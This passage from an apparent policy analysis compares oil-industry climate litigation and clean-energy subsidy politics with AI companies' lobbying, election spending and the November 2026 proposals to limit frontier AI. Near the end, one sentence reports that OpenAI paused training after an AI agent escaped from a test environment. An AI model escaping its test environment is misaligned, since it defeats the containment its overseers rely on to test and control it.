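The companies have meanwhile asked the U.S. Supreme Court for much the same protection. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor in April 2018. They want money for the local costs of heat, drought, floods and wildfires, and accuse the companies of selling fossil fuels while hiding the dangers. In May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 5 to 2 that the case could go ahead, and the companies appealed.

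Eleven states, the District of Columbia and dozens of local and tribal governments have similar cases, none of which has reached trial. In 2025 the US Supreme Court turned down an appeal over Honolulu's lawsuit, but it heard this one on October 5, 2026.

ExxonMobil and Suncor argue that a state cannot apply its own law to worldwide emissions. They say the Constitution reserves disputes about pollution that crosses state and national borders for federal law, and that the Clean Air Act bars Boulder's claims. They also warn that letting individual juries impose "ruinous liability" on an industry would be "a recipe for chaos". In its brief, the API predicts major economic disruption, but a group of economists supporting Boulder disputes this.

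Boulder replies that it wants compensation, not limits on emissions. States often let people sue over local harm from products made elsewhere, and Boulder's brief, quoted by Reichmann for Courthouse News, gives badly designed cars and asbestos as examples. Legal Planet, a law blog whose contributors mostly favor Boulder, points out that the Clean Air Act has clauses preserving state law. The blog also cites *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, in which the Supreme Court let a jury award punitive damages against a nuclear company under state law even though federal rules alone governed nuclear safety.

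The companies say that a large enough award works like a regulation, but whether it does depends on what the award is for. If courts charged a company $50 for every ton of emissions from its future products, it would face the same incentive as under a $50 carbon tax. Damages for fuel it sold decades ago do not change the cost of producing the next barrel, though they act more like a tax if the company expects to be sued over that barrel too.

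Both sides can use *International Paper v. Ouellette*, a 1987 pollution case. The Supreme Court ruled that people in Vermont could not use Vermont law against a New York paper mill that polluted a lake the two states share, but could still sue under New York law. Boulder's supporters emphasize that the victims kept a remedy. The companies can answer that nearly all the emissions behind Colorado's warming came from outside Colorado. *Ouellette* seems to be the most difficult precedent for Boulder, though it is less of a problem for claims about what the companies told people in Colorado.

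In September 2025 the Trump administration supported the companies by telling the Supreme Court that the Clean Air Act preempts Boulder's claims. Five months later its EPA weakened that argument by repealing the endangerment finding. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* raises the question of how the two positions fit together. The companies' constitutional argument does not depend on the act, so the repeal makes that argument more important to them.

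Some justices seemed skeptical of it at the hearing, according to Drugmand's *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (2026). The Associated Press' *U.S. Supreme Court weighs local governments’ climate change lawsuits* (2026) described key justices as wary of how far the lawsuits could reach but torn over the legal questions. Neither account gives much basis for predicting the result.

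The Court may not answer the main question. It can normally review a state court's decision only after a final judgment, so it asked both sides to discuss whether it has the power to hear the case yet. Boulder says the Court does not. Boulder also doubts that it could have brought the case in federal court, where a plaintiff has to show that the defendant caused its injury. That argument is awkward for Boulder because it will have to prove much the same thing to a Colorado jury.

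| Possible ruling | Effect on the lawsuits |
|---|---|
| **The Court has no jurisdiction yet** | Boulder's case continues in Colorado, and the others are unaffected |
| **Federal law does not bar the claims** | Boulder's case continues, and the others become harder to dismiss |
| **Colorado cannot apply its law to emissions elsewhere** | Claims about deception within a state may survive |
| **Federal law bars all such claims** | Boulder's case ends, and probably most of the others do too |

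The law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects a decision before July 2027 (*Climate Change and State Authority*). The last of these rulings would give the companies most of what the waiver in the 2017 plan offered, without a carbon tax. If the lawsuits survive and Congress does not pass the immunity bill, the companies would again have a reason to offer something in exchange for a waiver.

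## Industries created by climate policy as a counterweight

The carbon tax had many endorsers, but hardly any company depended on it to survive. Subsidies for wind and solar power have more committed supporters, because some of the companies that receive them would not exist without them. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way an enacted policy changes who has an interest in keeping it and how powerful those supporters are.

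### How a subsidy creates its own defenders

Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on wind farm subsidies and raises the money through electricity bills. In a country of 10 million households, each pays $10 a year, which few people will notice. Developers build wind farms, manufacturers open factories to supply them, and together they earn an extra $20 million a year. They also hire workers, rent land from farmers and pay local taxes, so unions, farmers and mayors have something to lose if the subsidy ends. The companies form a trade association and hire lobbyists.

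Then someone proposes to end the subsidy ten years early. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the companies would lose profits worth about $134 million. A $2 million campaign to save the subsidy is worth its cost if it raises the chance of keeping it by 1.5 percentage points. Before the subsidy existed, no company would have paid for that campaign. If it succeeds, the industry keeps growing and can ask for more next time.

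Olson expected the many people who benefit from a stable climate to be badly organized. A subsidy gets around this by giving a much smaller group a large stake in the same goal.

### Subsidies first, carbon prices later

In *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey, Eric Biber and John Zysman applied this idea to the order of policies. They advised governments to start with green industrial policy, meaning subsidies, purchase requirements and other support for particular clean industries. Once those industries are strong enough to be useful allies, governments can introduce a carbon price and raise it as the coalition grows. They accept that subsidies may look less efficient than a carbon price, but a carbon price imposes costs on companies that are already organized. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, sums up the argument as "carrots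 buy sticks" in *How to beat the climate crisis?*

In about two-thirds of the places studied that had a carbon price, support for renewable energy had come first. This is weak evidence that the subsidies helped carbon pricing pass. Subsidies are easier to pass, so they would probably come first anyway, and places where voters care about the climate are likely to adopt both.

Germany is a more direct example. A law that took effect in 1991 required utilities to buy wind and solar power at 90 percent of the average retail price. The large utilities, busy taking over the electricity system of the former East Germany, paid the law little attention. Germany's wind capacity grew from less than 100 megawatts in 1990 to about 4,400 by the end of 1999.

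In 1997, the German government proposed cutting the rates paid for renewable electricity. Wind companies demonstrated alongside metalworkers, farmers and church groups, and the proposal narrowly failed in a parliamentary committee. In 2000, parliament passed a stronger law that guaranteed prices for 20 years. Renewables supplied about 6 percent of German electricity that year and more than half in 2024. Germany joined the European permit market in 2005 and put its own price on heating and motor fuels in 2021.

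The new industry lost some policy fights. Germany cut its solar rates sharply in 2012, and annual installations fell from about 8,000 megawatts that year to less than 2,000 in 2014. By then, cheaper Chinese panels had driven several German manufacturers out of business, which left fewer companies to object.

### How Ohio's utilities fought back

In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes studies Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio to explain why successful clean energy laws often fail to lead to stronger ones. When a law passes, nobody knows exactly what it will do, and utilities and fossil fuel companies may underestimate what it will cost them. Once they find out, they try to weaken or repeal it. *Power Plays*, a UC Santa Barbara article about the book, says that many states have rolled back their renewable energy policies or made them toothless.

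Ohio's legislature voted almost unanimously in 2008 to require that 12.5 percent of the state's electricity come from renewable sources by 2025. In 2014 it froze the requirement for two years and required wind turbines to be built much farther from neighboring property, which stopped most new wind farms. As a result, the wind industry did not grow large enough to defend the law.

In 2019 the Ohio legislature cut the state's renewable energy requirement to 8.5 percent and gave two nuclear plants about $150 million a year. The utility company FirstEnergy, whose subsidiary owned the plants, had put about $60 million into a group that the speaker of the Ohio House secretly controlled. A jury convicted the speaker of racketeering in 2023. Legislators had repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021 but left the lower renewable requirement in place.

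*Renewable Energy Policy Implementation and Retrenchment in US States* contrasts Arizona and Ohio with California and Texas, which built a lot of renewable capacity early and then raised their targets. Policy feedback may therefore depend on whether the new industry becomes strong before its opponents organize. In California, the oil refiners Valero and Tesoro funded a 2010 ballot measure to suspend the state's climate law. Opponents of the measure, including clean technology investors, raised more than $30 million, about three times as much as its supporters. About 62 percent of voters rejected the measure.

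### The Inflation Reduction Act

The largest American test of this idea began in August 2022, when Democrats in Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) without any Republican votes. It created or expanded 20 tax credits for clean energy and energy efficiency. Bharat Ramamurti, a White House adviser at the time, later said he and his colleagues had hoped to create "the maximum political constituency" by linking the program to jobs and steering much of the investment to Republican areas (Olorunnipa, in *Biden’s climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*).

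According to Canary Media's *Chart*, companies invested about $320 billion in American clean energy after the Inflation Reduction Act passed, nearly 80 percent of it in Republican districts. They would have made some of these investments without the law. Republicans also represented 17 of the 20 districts that stood to gain most from the law's credit for manufacturing clean energy parts. In January 2025, when the party had only a few votes to spare in the House, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal.

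That March, 21 House Republicans asked their colleagues to preserve the credits, according to The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters’ Wishes on Clean Energy*. In May the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that ended many of them quickly. The Hill's *House moderates accept sledgehammer approach to green energy tax credits* reports that party leaders had made the cuts stricter to win over conservatives, and that most of the moderates who had objected to the original text voted for the stricter version. All 17 Republicans from the top manufacturing districts also voted for the bill.

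In June a group of House Republicans (2025) wrote to the Senate asking it to soften the cuts they had just approved. The Senate softened some of them and passed the bill 51 to 50, and the House accepted the Senate's version in July by 218 to 214. pv magazine reports that Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Thomas Massie of Kentucky were the only House Republicans to vote against it, so at least 19 of the 21 who had defended the credits in March voted for it.

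These votes don't clearly show how much local investment mattered, because the bill also contained tax cuts, immigration measures and most of President Trump's other priorities, and a Republican who voted against it risked a primary challenge. Changes to the text are better evidence. The Senate gave wind and solar developers another year to start construction and dropped a proposed tax on projects that used too much Chinese equipment. Local investment therefore seems to have led to better terms for developers, but not to enough votes to stop the repeal.

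### What the 2025 law ended and kept

The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) lists the law's changes to the credits. The estimates run to 2033 or 2034, depending on the credit.

| Credit | Change in July 2025 | Saving to the government |
|---|---|---|
| **Electric vehicles** | Ended for vehicles bought after September 2025 | $190 billion |
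| **Home solar panels and efficiency improvements** | Ended after 2025 | $99 billion |
| **New clean power plants and batteries** | Wind and solar had to start construction by July 4, 2026, or must produce power before 2028; other technologies keep the full credit until about 2033 | $152 billion |
| **Factories making clean energy parts** | Shortened for wind parts and critical minerals, with a new credit for coal used in steelmaking | $49 billion |
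| **Hydrogen** | Construction must start before 2028 instead of 2033 | $6 billion |
| **Existing nuclear plants** | Kept | None |
| **Carbon capture** | Kept, with about 40% more for reused carbon | Costs $11 billion more |
| **Clean fuels, such as biodiesel** | Extended from 2027 to 2029 | Costs $26 billion more |

The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, calculates in *Taking Stock of Energy and Climate Policy Since 2020* that the main tax credits for electricity, hydrogen, carbon capture and manufacturing will keep about 60 percent of the value that Congress's tax experts estimated in 2023. That figure excludes the credits for cars and homes, which fared much worse. The group also notes that 12 grant programs worth nearly $29 billion survived intact. Several help rural and farming communities, which have close ties to the Republican majority.

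### Who lobbied for the credits

The American Clean Power Association, which represents wind, solar and battery companies, spent a record $3.8 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2025, up from $510,000 in the previous three months. The Solar Energy Industries Association also spent a record amount, $950,000. The Nuclear Energy Institute spent only $320,000, less than in the previous quarter, according to the Axios (2025) summary of the disclosures, but the credits for nuclear power survived.

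Money therefore does not explain which credits survived. Trump had campaigned against wind power and electric cars, and many Republicans already liked nuclear power. Jeff Navin, a lobbyist for solar manufacturers and battery companies, said that nuclear, biofuel and individual solar manufacturing companies had done better after sending their chief executives to the Capitol (Cama and Brugger, 2025, *Lobbyists spent millions to save green energy. Wins were few*).

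The American Petroleum Institute lobbied on the credits for carbon capture, hydrogen and clean fuels. Lobbying disclosures do not show which side a group took, but oil companies have projects in all three fields. The institute's president said the law "includes almost all of our priorities", Inside Climate News reported.

### Did local investment change votes or opinions?

Several studies have tested whether the IRA won the political support its designers expected. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (Miao, Finnegan and Andersson, 2026) compared counties that received investment because of the law with similar counties that did not. It found no consistent reward or punishment for the Democrats in the 2024 elections for president, Congress and governor.

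Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed 5,000 people in 2024 for *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*. Those who lived closer to new clean energy projects were more likely to notice them but no more likely to credit the Biden administration. Respondents saw governors as most responsible, and governors had claimed credit more often than the White House had.

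The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, by Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, also found no gain for Kamala Harris in counties with new clean energy factories. To find out why, Bergquist and Shepherd interviewed people near two Ford battery plants. The plants were supposed to create 1,700 jobs in Michigan and 5,000 in Kentucky, and almost everyone interviewed welcomed the jobs. But most did not think the projects depended on federal policy, and Ford had announced the Kentucky plant before the IRA existed. The future factory workers were not yet there to organize, while people who disliked the Michigan plant already lived nearby. In August 2024 they voted out three local officials who had supported it.

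Other studies found effects on some groups. Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, found that climate investment moved votes 2 to 3 percentage points toward the Democrats in counties exposed to both import competition and the costs of cutting emissions. These counties mainly had a lot of polluting manufacturing rather than fossil fuel production.

*Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir 2026) studied opinions on policy instead of votes. The Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) offered larger credits in areas that relied on fossil fuel jobs and had unemployment at or above the national average. Balkir compared these areas with others that had similar fossil fuel employment but lower unemployment. Support for state renewable energy requirements rose by 5 percentage points more where the credits were larger, and by 10.5 points among Republicans who did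 not identify strongly with their party. Construction wages also rose by 7 percent.

These results can all be true, because a moderate Republican may come to like wind farms and still vote for a Republican who wants to end their subsidies, if other issues matter more. A subsidy can therefore make people like an industry without making them vote against politicians who oppose it.

Clean energy groups have since become more involved in elections. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and Canary Media's *Solar PAC got revenge on clean energy’s enemies in Congress* reports that most Republicans targeted by a solar industry political fund lost their seats. The fund may have picked vulnerable members, so their losses do not show that its money decided the races. Abrahams (2026), in *What Do the Results of the Midterm Elections Mean for Clean Energy*, thinks the new Congress is unlikely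 to reverse the federal rollbacks, and Trump has said he will use his veto aggressively.

### Why new industries are weaker than they look

The power plant in the earlier example earns $100 million a year for 30 years, which is worth about $1,126 million today. If a wind company expects to earn the same amount starting ten years later, its future profits are worth about $522 million today, or $261 million if the project has only an even chance of going ahead. The power plant's owner then has more than four times as much to protect, and can pay lobbyists from this year's profits while the wind company is still borrowing money.

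Much of the IRA's investment was at this early stage in 2025. Rhodium Group counted 2,203 unfinished projects worth $517 billion whose tax credits the new law shortened or restricted. Competition further weakens clean energy companies by passing much of the subsidy on to customers as lower prices. Those customers are scattered, like the people in Olson's theory, and few know why their power is cheaper.

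Incumbent energy companies also own many of the clean energy assets. NextEra Energy is the largest American producer of wind and solar power, but it also owns a Florida utility that mostly burns natural gas. Its lobbying spending barely rose during the 2025 fight, from $2.1 million to $2.2 million, while Duke Energy and Southern Company cut theirs. These totals cover every issue the companies lobbied on. Companies that depended on clean energy increased their spending much more. Cama and Brugger report that the rooftop solar company Sunrun spent more than six times as much as a year earlier, and the solar manufacturer First Solar more than twice as much.

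### Growth in solar, batteries and electric cars

An industry too small to defend a policy today may be large enough in a few years. Clean energy has grown quickly, especially in China.

| | World total in 2020 | World total in 2024 | China's share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New solar capacity** | About 140,000 megawatts | About 600,000 megawatts | More than half |
| **New battery storage on the grid** | About 5,000 megawatts | More than 60,000 megawatts | More than half |
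| **Electric car sales, including plug-in hybrids** | About 3 million | About 17 million | Nearly two-thirds |

Solar installations roughly quadrupled in four years, electric car sales grew more than fivefold, and battery storage grew about twelvefold. Clean energy industries made up roughly a tenth of China's economy in 2024, so its government has a strong reason to want other countries to buy these industries' products. But many of the largest Chinese solar manufacturers lost money that year because they had built too many factories. China also kept building coal plants.

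Chinese companies cannot do much to defend American subsidies either. The 2025 law denies credits to many projects with ties to China, and Republicans used China's dominance of the battery industry as an argument against the plants in Michigan and Kentucky. Cheap foreign equipment helps American developers but also makes their industry easier to attack.

Falling costs may protect clean energy better than lobbying does. *Glass Half Full* (Bermel 2026) modeled American electricity from 2025 to 2035 and found that, on average, 74 percent of the new clean capacity expected under the earlier policies would still be built. The share was 80 percent for large solar farms and 83 percent for batteries, but only 47 percent for onshore wind. The model leaves out the Trump administration's permit freezes and stop-work orders, which have reduced construction further. Even so, when Congress next debates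 subsidies for solar and batteries, both industries will probably be much larger and less dependent on them.

### How CFC substitutes differed

The Montreal Protocol did not need a new industry to defend it, because DuPont and the other large CFC producers expected to sell the substitutes themselves. They already had the factories, customers, lobbyists and trade association that a new industry would have taken years to build. Policy feedback was also much faster than in climate policy. Within four years of the treaty, DuPont wanted an earlier phase-out.

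Newcomers such as Petroferm took business from the CFC producers, but the Montreal Protocol's survival did not depend on them. Solar and battery companies, by contrast, have to defend climate policy against fossil fuel companies that mostly do not make solar panels or batteries.

Carbon capture is one of the few clean technologies that oil companies are well placed to sell, but it does not give them the reason DuPont had to want its old product banned. Most of the carbon dioxide that American companies reuse goes into aging oil fields to push out more oil. The 2025 law raised the tax credit for this use to match the credit for permanent storage.

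## What the comparison says about lobbying by AI developers

Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, about as many as there were large CFC producers. Some fund campaigns against AI laws, while others fund campaigns for them. In November 2026, two of the leading companies proposed limits on their own technology.

### The companies and their suppliers

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, also develop advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a critical account of the industry's political spending.

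Nvidia is the leading maker of the chips used to train and run AI models. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the company's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centers. Investment firms such as Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in AI companies.

Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The best are Chinese, and Mistral in France and Amazon in the United States also publish them. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Amazon's new model passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. By those figures, Anthropic's model cost nearly eight times as much per task solved.

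Olson's formula suggests that the AI industry will organize easily. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 elections. That is less than 0.02 percent of OpenAI's value, so either of the two leading companies could have justified paying all of it. But the donors disagreed about what they wanted.

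### State laws and attempts to override them

The House version of the 2025 budget bill that ended many clean energy credits also contained a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so opponents of those laws still needed Congress to override them.

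Later proposals offered some federal regulation in return for preempting state laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a June 2026 draft by two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws.

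Three states have passed laws for developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI, with revenue of about $50 billion a year, takes in $1 million in roughly ten minutes. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

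Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 shortly before it passed in September 2025. OpenAI did not, and asked the governor to treat companies as complying if they followed the European Union's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, both companies welcomed it and called for a federal law. This resembles the home state effect among electric utilities, because a company that already publishes a safety framework for California has less to lose from a similar requirement in New York.

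### The money in the 2026 elections

Most of the industry's election money went through super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Main backers | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna ($25 million) | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025 | Light national rules that override state laws |
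| **Meta's groups** | Meta | $65 million, of which Meta took back $25 million | Electing candidates friendly to the industry |
| **Public First** | Anthropic ($40 million to an affiliated nonprofit); its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) | At least $41 million from these two donors | Stronger safeguards |

Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. This restriction, like BP's similar one on its dues to the American Petroleum Institute, may change little in practice.

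The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. OpenAI had welcomed the RAISE Act, but its president was a major donor to Leading the Future. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future punished one legislator without electing an opponent of regulation.

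After the primaries, the funds mostly avoided close races, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican in the South Carolina Senate race. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on congressional races, several times the known combined cost of the Global Climate Coalition and its 1997 advertising campaign, even after adjusting for inflation. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

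Some donors had already pulled back. Brockman told staff in September that he would not give Leading the Future a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely 2026) attributes the decision to pressure from OpenAI employees. By mid-October Meta had taken back its $25 million, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos 2026). Texaco and General Motors left the Global Climate Coalition in much the same way but still opposed the treaty, so these withdrawals don't show that either donor had come to favor regulation.

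### What three kinds of rule would cost

Whether a developer fights a rule should depend partly on what it could still do with its chips and data centers under the rule. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on computing, half to train new models and half to run existing ones for customers.

| Rule | Use of the chips | Yearly cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| **A reporting duty** | Unchanged | $0.1 billion, for 200 employees at $500,000 each |
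| **A liability rule** | Unchanged, though the company may turn away risky customers | $0.3 billion, for a 1 percent chance of a $30 billion claim |
| **A cap that halves training** | A quarter of the computing needs other work | $1 billion if that work earns 80 percent of what the computing costs, $4 billion if it earns 20 percent |

Chips are much easier to repurpose than oil fields. A data center built for training can usually run finished models instead, or its owner can rent it to a bank or laboratory. But if a cap made every developer do this at once, computing prices would fall, and the loss would be closer to $4 billion than $1 billion.

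Chips also lose value within several years, while a coal plant can earn money for decades, so a developer could adjust to a cap by buying fewer new ones. Nvidia would then lose sales every year, as the railroads would have if utilities had stopped burning coal. Chipmakers therefore have more reason than developers to fight a cap, although they might welcome a reporting requirement that applies only to their customers.

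The table leaves out the income developers would lose from models they would never build, which is probably the largest cost of a cap to them. OpenAI's value is about 20 times its annual revenue, so investors must expect enormous growth. If $750 billion of a company's $1 trillion value depends on future models and a cap removes a fifth of that $750 billion, its shareholders lose $150 billion. They would lose less if the company could grow by selling its existing models to more customers.

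The companies' record mostly fits this ranking of costs. They accepted reporting duties fairly readily, but in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Anthropic was the exception, saying after it won amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

### Who would gain from burdening rivals

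DuPont could not sell its expensive substitutes while CFCs were legal. The closest equivalent in AI to a CFC ban is a rule that open-weight models could not meet. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the law required developers to keep control of every powerful model, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling theirs and would no longer face their cheapest competitors.

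The state laws do not create a barrier to new companies. The revenue threshold in New York's RAISE Act, for example, exempts small developers entirely. A federal power to block unsafe models could create such a barrier, depending on how officials defined "unsafe".

A shared limit on training could also help the leaders by reducing what they spend to keep up with each other. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training. If only one halves its spending, it saves $5 billion but loses $15 billion of profit to the other. If a rule makes both halve their spending, neither gains an advantage and each saves $5 billion. But if a foreign company outside the rule takes $8 billion of profit from each, each ends up $3 billion worse off.

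*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies do not fall behind. The foreign competitor in the example helps explain why Amodei combines his call for a slowdown with support for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He may well support the restrictions on security grounds, but they also suit Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, and cost Nvidia, which would like to sell chips to those developers.

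### How credible is the threat of stricter rules?

The threat of strict rules for AI developers grew during 2026. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns ran advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message. But the election results also suggest that the threat grew, since voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

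The federal government had also shown that it could restrict one company's products. According to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026), it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards.

The advertisements, however, most often focused on the cost of living and political corruption. A voter who objects to a data center in her town may have no opinion on how companies should train models. President Trump can also veto any bill from the new Democratic Congress, and he has preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,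 summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". But the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

If a strict rule would cost a developer $10 billion and a mild one $1 billion, endorsing the mild rule makes sense once the chance of the strict one is above 10 percent, provided the endorsement ensures that the mild rule passes and the strict one doesn't. After the 2026 elections, a developer could reasonably think the chance of a strict rule over the next several years was that high, though the chance of one before 2029 is probably lower if Congress has to override a veto.

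### The proposals of November 2026

On November 23, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with a shared measure called perplexity (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved.

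Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ* to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*). For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity on some agreed text.

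Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. He published Anthropic's scores anyway and offered to work with OpenAI.

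Amodei (2026) published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on the same day that Altman and Brockman published theirs. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants development to slow down. He proposes a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and some way to pace the most advanced models overall. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

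A ceiling and a waiting period would affect the leader differently. If one company is four months ahead and both must stop at the same ceiling, its rival catches up four months later. If both must instead wait 60 days after each new model, both are delayed and the leader can keep its lead. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked an Anthropic model first and an OpenAI model second, so each company proposed the kind of limit that suited its position in the ranking. That could easily be a coincidence, because the lead changes often and Amodei also wants some limit on overall progress.

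### Conviction, commercial interest or strategy

Vormedal and Meckling's categories of sincere and strategic support leave out the possibility that a company's leaders support a costly rule because they believe it will prevent a disaster, rather than for profit or out of fear of a stricter one.

Anthropic has the stronger claim to be acting from conviction. Amodei opposed the freeze on state laws in June 2025, when supporting it would have pleased the administration. He wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that complying with the federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. The oil companies behind the 2017 carbon tax plan asked for almost the opposite on both points. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six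 weeks. Amodei calls this delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

OpenAI says that in September it stopped training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. If so, it also gave something up. But its proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax was vague in the same way. OpenAI published its proposal four weeks after an election in which the industry's spending had largely failed. That timing is consistent with a strategic motive, but also with a reaction to the escape, and the September pause came before the vote.

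The critics mostly think the companies are doing too little. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers, who counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, also point out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if necessary. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, so they agree more about Anthropic's conduct than about what the law should require.

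The statement came out while Anthropic was preparing its first public sale of shares. Its presentations to investors began on November 10, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei published his plan after the shares had begun trading, and that they rose by about 8 percent that morning. Investors who expected the delay and the proposed law to cost Anthropic a great deal would probably have sold. Investors may instead have thought that the measures would cost Anthropic little, that they would hurt competitors more, or that Congress would not pass them, but one morning's trading cannot show which of these explanations is right.

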